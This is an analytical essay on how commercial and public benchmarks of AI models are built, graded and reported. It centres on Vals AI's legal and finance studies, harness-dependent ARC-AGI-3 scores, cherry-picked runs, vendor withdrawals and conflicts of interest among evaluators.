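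Marking is also automated in this test. Vals AI reports that its judge, GPT 5.4, agrees with the majority of three experts 87.4% of the time, compared with 83.4% for an individual expert. However, if the judge wrongly fails one item, the model loses the whole question. Waters said in *AI Tools Surpass Lawyers in Legal Research Accuracy, Vals Report Finds* that "there won't ever be a pure automated answer for this."

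In finance, Vals AI released a new version of its test of analysts' work on 12 May 2026, with harder questions and tighter limits on rounding errors. Vals AI's *Finance Agent v1.1* (2026) lists a top score of 64.37% on the old version. By 9 June, Gemini 3.5 Flash led the new one with 57.86% and Claude Fable 5 had 56.31%, according to Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2* (2026). Because the test changed, the lower scores don't mean that models got worse. Vals AI's error bars cover only the variation between three runs of each model. The choice of 450 test questions adds up to about 2.3 points of uncertainty, more than Gemini's lead over Claude.

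One public example shows how the grading works. The model had to determine whether the health insurer Centene owed its policyholders a rebate in 2020 or 2025 and, if not, in which year it came closer. It also had to give each year's medical loss ratio, the share of premiums that an insurer spends on medical care. US insurers owe rebates when this ratio falls below a minimum, usually 80% or 85%. The model could search company filings and the web, read documents and do calculations. It found ratios of 86.2% for 2020 and 91.9% for 2025, and correctly concluded that the company as a whole had come closer in 2020.

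But the model also answered that Centene had owed rebates in both years, because the rules apply to each plan in each state. It cited a Centene subsidiary that had to pay $87.5 million to customers in Missouri in 2025. A jury of three language models graded the answer against weighted checks, including "dealbreakers" that reduce the score to zero if failed. The model scored 60%, losing the other 40 points because it didn't state that the company owed no rebate in either year.

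The model's answer seems better than the one the rubric required. The rubric appears to rely on the company-wide ratio, but a low ratio in one state can trigger a rebate even when the company-wide ratio is high. Vals AI wants every question to have a single, unambiguous answer, and this one does not. The material is realistic and an analyst might get a question like it, but the score partly measures whether the model made the same simplification as the question's author. One example can't show how common this is among the hidden questions.

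### What the tests leave out

Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) raises several objections to the October study. The products had to answer a single question with no follow-up, whereas a lawyer would rephrase it or add context. The human lawyers had no strong incentive to keep researching, and no supervising partner to make them try again. The study also left out everything a vendor builds around the model, such as workflows and connections to a firm's own documents.

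Vals AI accepts much of this. It acknowledges that a single prompt isn't quite how lawyers do research, and that it used none of the products' special workflows. Waters told Artificial Lawyer that accuracy isn't the only thing that matters, but that measuring how well products serve their users at scale is a "huge challenge". She argued that a clear measure of accuracy still helps, because buyers can then ask what else they want from a product and what that is worth to them. The objection about the lawyers' effort applies less to the February study because its lawyers thought they had a real client, though they too had no partner checking their work.

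Waters also pointed out that the October study didn't cover research for court filings, where public chatbots have caused the biggest problems. By then there were more than 370 reported cases worldwide of court submissions with invented citations or faulty legal analysis from AI. For a test meant to guide high-stakes use, leaving out this research seems more serious than leaving out the product layer.

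*Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* (2025), by the legal services company Elevate, instead asks whether readers of the February study can apply its findings to their own decisions. It argues that the fewer details an evaluator gives, the more readers have to rely on their own assumptions. Elevate's *Debunking the Myth* (2025) rejects the claim that AI is "better than humans", which spread after both studies. Elevate accepts that the February report itself claimed to be no more than a "vibe check", but Vals AI made a stronger claim when it wrote that lawyers could use AI for summaries "with high confidence".

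Figures in the October report support Elevate's point about details. The AI products beat the lawyers on 150 questions by an average of 31 points, and where the lawyers won, their average lead was 9 points. Those margins imply an overall AI lead of at least 21 points, but the published scores differ by only 5 to 9. Perhaps Vals AI calculated the margins differently, such as by using the best AI answer to each question, but readers can't tell from the report.

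Tests can therefore be more or less realistic. A question written by a law firm is closer to practice than one from the bar exam, and a three-hour research task is closer still, but both differ from watching a lawyer use a product on a client's case. Neither VLAIR study compared its scores with how well the products later worked inside firms. That comparison would be the most direct way to find out whether realistic tests predict performance better than exams do.

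Developers can build realistic tests too. Thomson Reuters has its own, called CoCounsel Bench. *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (Alexander, 2026) describes experienced attorneys reviewing the company's product on 50 complex tasks. Alexander, a vice-president at Thomson Reuters, argues, much as Krishnan does, that a high score means little if the tasks don't capture how legal work unfolds. Nearly all major law firms use Thomson Reuters products, so the company may know what lawyers need at least as well as Vals AI does.

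## Who runs the test, who pays for it and who answers for the result

A company that sells AI can test it honestly on realistic, private questions and still publish a misleading score, because it has so many choices to make.

### How an honest score can mislead

Paxton AI, which sells a legal assistant, announced more than 94% accuracy on what it called the "Stanford Hallucination Benchmark". The figure may well be correct, but the test covered only whether a court had explicitly overruled an earlier case. Guha, Zhang and colleagues report in *There is no free benchmark* that very simple programs looking only at which words appear do almost perfectly on it. They also report that after the 2024 Stanford study found false information in about a third of one tool's answers, Thomson Reuters replied that its own tests showed an error rate of 10%. Both figures could be right for different questions,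 but outsiders can't tell without knowing how the company built its test.

Developers also choose how to set up a test. Google once reported that Gemini had beaten GPT-4 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, with an unusual prompting method. When researchers tested both models in the same way, GPT-4 scored higher. On SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 programming tasks, OpenAI reported scores on 477, while Anthropic eventually used all 500. Anthropic also averaged its scores over 25 attempts for one model and 5 for a later one. There may have been good reasons for these choices, but they make the scores hard to compare.

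Then the developer decides which runs to publish. Suppose it tries five equally good set-ups, and each score has a random error of two points (strictly, a standard deviation of two points). If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the highest of five scores is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the true one. Reporting only the best run therefore adds

1.16 × 2 ≈ 2.3 points

With ten set-ups, the gain would be about 3.1 points. If a rival with an equally good model publishes a single run, the developer with five runs will have the higher score five times in six, because each of the six runs is equally likely to score highest. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5 instead of being independent, the gain from five set-ups falls to about 1.6 points.

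OpenAI changed some of its published scores after it launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Fortune compared saved copies of the launch post and found changes to five measures. Astra's hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. The FrontierMath score of a competing model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, fell from 87.8% to 78% and then rose to 83%. Some of the edits helped Anthropic, and OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few points with the model version, set-up and run. That is plausible, but it also means a developer often has several defensible numbers to choose from. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI defended late changes as routine but suggested that companies should at least have to say what they changed.

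### One harness for every model

The harness can affect a model's score far more than luck does. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that come without instructions, and the score depends partly on how many moves a model needs compared with people. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in a harness adapted for OpenAI's models but 70.3% in the standard one. These results come from ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the test, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes them in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

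The harness even affects which model appears better. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% in the standard harness, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). ARC Prize's *Results* lists it at 97.72%, presumably from an adapted harness. So GPT-6.2 Astra is about two points ahead of Fable 5.2 in one comparison and almost nine points behind in the other.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains how such gaps arise, using an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. Once the record of play passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized older material instead of dropping it, a method it calls compaction. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3%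 to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output.

ARC Prize reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that it tested the model in both the standard harness and an adapted one. At its highest reasoning setting, the model scored 62.7% in the standard harness. In the adapted one, it scored 96.7% even with the reasoning setting at "none", and 99.9% at best. OpenAI announced the 99.9% in its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, and many people then compared it with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored in the standard harness. TNW admits it made this mistake in its own coverage. The fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still an enormous improvement.

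The lower score isn't necessarily the true one, since the adapted harness uses features that any OpenAI customer can turn on. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, accepts general-purpose settings of this kind but rules out harnesses built for the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He acknowledges that using different settings for different developers creates "a potential parity issue", but thinks this is acceptable if the evaluator clearly reports the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes both results.

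Vals AI's fixed harness takes the choice of set-up away from the developer, which protects against cherry-picking. But the ARC-AGI-3 results suggest that a common harness can badly understate the ability of a model trained to work with other tools, and an evaluator can make this mistake in good faith. Vals AI seems to recognise the problem. It runs many of its benchmarks inside coding agents, including the developer's own if there is one, such as Claude Code or Codex. It also uses custom harnesses from teams it works with.

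Buyers need to know which harness produced a score. A programmer who works in Codex should want the result from Codex, while a company building its own software around a model may learn more from a plain, common harness. Krishnan adds that Vals AI has released the software that runs its tests, which should let developers check it for faults without seeing the hidden questions.

### Vendors who could leave

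Krishnan thinks outside testing also changes how buyers and sellers behave. He told Artificial Lawyer in 2025 that law firms were suffering from "pilot fatigue", exhaustion from trying out many products in detail, and that a third-party benchmark could help. He also called a benchmark "very motivating", because vendors would all wonder how they compared. The 2026 post adds that AI developers need a credible way to show progress.

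The evidence for the last claim is fairly good. Krishnan reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI have all cited Vals AI's results in their model cards. OpenAI's launch graphs for GPT-6.2 included the Vals Science Index. Mowshowitz calls such graphs "as always somewhat selected", so developers can cherry-pick outside scores too. But readers can look up the omitted scores if the evaluator has published them, which is rarely possible with a developer's internal tests.

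The legal studies support Krishnan less well, because vendors took part by consent and could withdraw after Vals AI had tested them. LexisNexis entered Lexis+ AI in the first study but withdrew it from the sections that Vals AI published in February 2025. LexisNexis told Artificial Lawyer that a major upgrade had made the analysis "out-of-date and inaccurate". vLex, whose product appeared in that study, agreed to join the October study of legal research but left before publication. A vLex spokesperson told LawSites that the benchmark was not designed for enterprise AI tools and that the company was open to joining future studies. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not enter the October study and gave LawSites no reason. According to Legal IT Insider, Vals AI said that vendors had signed up for legal research when it was part of the first study, but chose not to be included once it became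 a separate report.

Some of these reasons have merit. Vals AI collected the answers for the October study in July, and three months is a long time for a product that changes often, but Artificial Lawyer points out that the delay affected every vendor equally. vLex's complaint also has some basis, since the study left out the workflows around each product. There is no public evidence that either company left because of a bad score, or even that both had seen their scores.

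Artificial Lawyer also reported that at least one "big player" took part in the October study and then kept its results private. It didn't name the company, though vLex fits the description. It suggested that large vendors have more to lose, because even a one-point defeat by a small competitor would be embarrassing.

A right to withdraw can bias an independent study much as a developer's choice of its best run does. Suppose many products each have a true score of 75%, with a random error of four points, and every product that scores below 75% is withdrawn. The remaining products would average about 78%. Although an outside evaluator would have reported each score honestly, the published scores together would make the products look better than they are.

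The withdrawals also make the studies less helpful to tired buyers. The February study could help a firm narrow its choice of tools for summarising documents. But the October study included none of the three largest legal research platforms, so a firm choosing between them still had to run its own pilots. The study also put the most pressure on small vendors that wanted attention and the least on the vendors whose tools most lawyers use.

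Voluntary testing can still work if buyers expect it. Euro NCAP has published crash-test ratings for cars since 1997, and manufacturers take part because good ratings sell cars. At first they complained that the tests were too severe for any car to earn the top rating, but Volvo earned it five months later. If law firms refused to pilot untested products, legal AI vendors would have a similar reason to take part. Vals AI could also make vendors commit before they see any scores and name everyone who withdraws. It disclosed LexisNexis's withdrawal in February. Stricter terms might drive some vendors away, but a smaller study with complete results could be more useful than a larger one that vendors can leave when they like.

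### How independent Vals AI is

An evaluator can be independent in its ownership, its income, its access to the systems it tests and its methods. Vals AI calls itself "the independent evaluator of artificial intelligence". It doesn't build the models it ranks, so it is clearly independent in that basic sense, but its other ties need a closer look.

The August 2026 funding round raised $40 million and valued Vals AI at $400 million. Andreessen Horowitz led it, and the other investors were 8VC, Bloomberg Beta, HRT Ventures and NextLadder Ventures. None of these is a leading model developer, but a venture firm may own parts of many AI companies. Andreessen Horowitz was a founding investor in LMArena, the company behind the Chatbot Arena rankings, as Midha (2025) announced in *Investing in LMArena*. The firm publishes a list of its investments but omits companies that haven't given permission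 to be named, so an outsider can't use the list to rule out a stake in a company that Vals AI tests.

Krishnan writes that Vals AI's revenue has grown to eight times the total for 2025 and that its number of customers has doubled. Some customers use Vals AI to choose models, and others use it to measure their own products against the best available. The company also licenses its private validation questions. It therefore sells services to the kinds of companies whose systems it evaluates, but Krishnan doesn't say how much revenue comes from companies that appear in its rankings. Vals AI could risk offending any of them if they supplied 5% of its revenue, but that would be much harder if they supplied 60%.

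Vals AI also depends on the companies it tests for access. It needs a vendor's cooperation to test many legal products, and early access from a developer to publish scores on the day a model comes out. Even when an outside group runs a ranking, its access arrangements can let developers select their best result. Guha and colleagues cite an analysis which found that Chatbot Arena's undisclosed policies let a few preferred developers privately test many versions of a model and publish only the best. There is no evidence that Vals AI has made such arrangements, and its limits on private test runs should make this kind of selection harder.

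Vals AI also shares some control over its methods. It made its RSI Index, named for recursive self-improvement (AI systems helping to build better AI systems), with CoreWeave, which rents computing power to AI companies. CoreWeave profits when demand for AI computing grows, so it would be useful to know who chose the tasks and who could veto the results. NextLadder Ventures' *Leading AI Models Still Missing Critical Details When Giving Financial Advice* (2026) announced a benchmark that NextLadder and Vals AI released jointly in November 2026. The title is critical of leading models, but NextLadder owns part of Vals AI and so has a financial interest in the evaluator. And when Vals AI uses OpenAI's GPT 5.4 to grade legal research, any bias in GPT 5.4 toward answers like its own could help OpenAI's models.

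None of this shows that Vals AI has changed a score to please anyone. The usual safeguard is a public policy on conflicts of interest, but the company's account of its methods doesn't include one. ARC Prize, which also takes money from AI developers, does publish one. It discloses its donors and requires staff and board members to declare any interest in a developer and stay out of decisions about testing it. Sponsors can't delay results, which ARC Prize promises to publish within 30 days of a model's release, or of the end of testing if the model is already public. Three outside academics review its methods but don't check every score.

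Published rules also let outsiders notice when an evaluator seems to break them, and ask why. ARC Prize says it caps each semi-private test run at $10,000, yet it lists GPT-6 Astra's runs at about $17,000 to $50,000. There may be a good explanation for the difference.

### Rating agencies and auditors

Li and colleagues compare Vals AI with the credit-rating agencies Moody's and S&P, financial auditors, and UL, which certifies product safety. They argue that a market works better when buyers have a trusted third party to measure what sellers offer. The general argument is sound, but the rating agencies are an awkward example of it.

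A company that issues bonds usually pays the agency that rates them, and it can approach several agencies and use the most favourable rating. Before the 2008 financial crisis, Moody's and S&P gave top ratings to many securities built from risky home loans, and a large number of them later failed or lost most of their value. The agencies did not own the loans or issue the securities. Li and colleagues leave this history out, although it raises the most obvious objection to their comparison.

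Reputation is a weaker restraint on an evaluator when customers take years to discover that a rating was wrong, and private questions make errors harder to discover. A defender of Vals AI could argue that it would be foolish to sell good scores because its business depends on its reputation, but the rating agencies could have made the same argument. Vals AI is in a better position than the agencies in one respect, since some of its customers are buyers who want accurate scores.

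Companies also pay the auditors who examine them, but auditors work under much stricter rules. Public companies must have audits and follow common accounting standards, and in the United States a public board has overseen the auditors since 2002. By contrast, a vendor can withdraw from a Vals AI legal study it dislikes. The comparison with auditing therefore supports regulating evaluators more than it supports trusting a particular one.

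### Public bodies, shared rules and buyers' own tests

"At the end of the day, someone has to do the benchmarking," Neel Guha says in Stanford HAI's *Legal AI’s Legibility Problem* (2026). His co-authors include the Stanford law professor Daniel Ho, who also co-wrote the 2024 Stanford study that Krishnan criticised. Guha and his colleagues conclude that organisations with enough money and access tend to have conflicts of interest, while more trustworthy ones tend to lack money or expertise. Academics, for instance, often can't get access to legal products. Journals expect them to publish their questions, which spoils the questions for later use, and offer them little reward for running an old test on new products.

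Their analysis covers vendors, buyers, academics and independent groups, and public bodies, but has no separate category for commercial evaluators like Vals AI. Such a company can fill some of the gaps because it can pay experts, keep questions private and repeat a test for years without needing a new research finding each time. But this exposes it to some of the commercial pressures that academics usually avoid. Academics can have commercial ties too. Guha once consulted for Casetext, the company that created CoCounsel, though the journal disclosed this alongside the paper.

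If there were enough money, the authors would prefer an independent institution that does all the testing itself. Their model is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which has periodically tested facial recognition systems since 1994. It uses private data, and buyers can see how well a system works for particular groups of people. This is close to what Krishnan wants, but NIST has no investors and doesn't need to sell services to vendors. The authors warn, however, that recent government cuts have weakened NIST, and they doubt that a federal body could write good tests of state law.

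A cheaper option is a consortium. Academics and large technology companies created MLPerf in 2018 to agree on how to measure the performance of machine-learning hardware. Developers of language models could similarly agree on the harness, the number of attempts and the questions for each public test. Such an agreement would have prevented the mismatched scores on SWE-bench Verified, but it wouldn't stop a company from leaving out a test on which its model did badly unless it also required members to publish every result.

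Buyers know their own work best. A law firm can test a product on its real documents, with its own lawyers, in the way it would use the product. But Guha and colleagues expect firms to keep the results to themselves, because knowing which tool works best gives a firm an advantage over its competitors. Small firms and legal charities would gain little from these unshared results. Vals AI now also sells Vals Smith, a product for in-house tests that builds a custom coding benchmark from a company's own code. For a large software company, that may be more useful than any public ranking.

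All these arrangements mainly measure ability, while a safety audit checks whether a model could cause serious harm and whether its developer's safeguards work. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December under the White House accord of September 2026. Even a perfect score on a legal research test would give those auditors very little evidence about whether the developer can keep the model under control.
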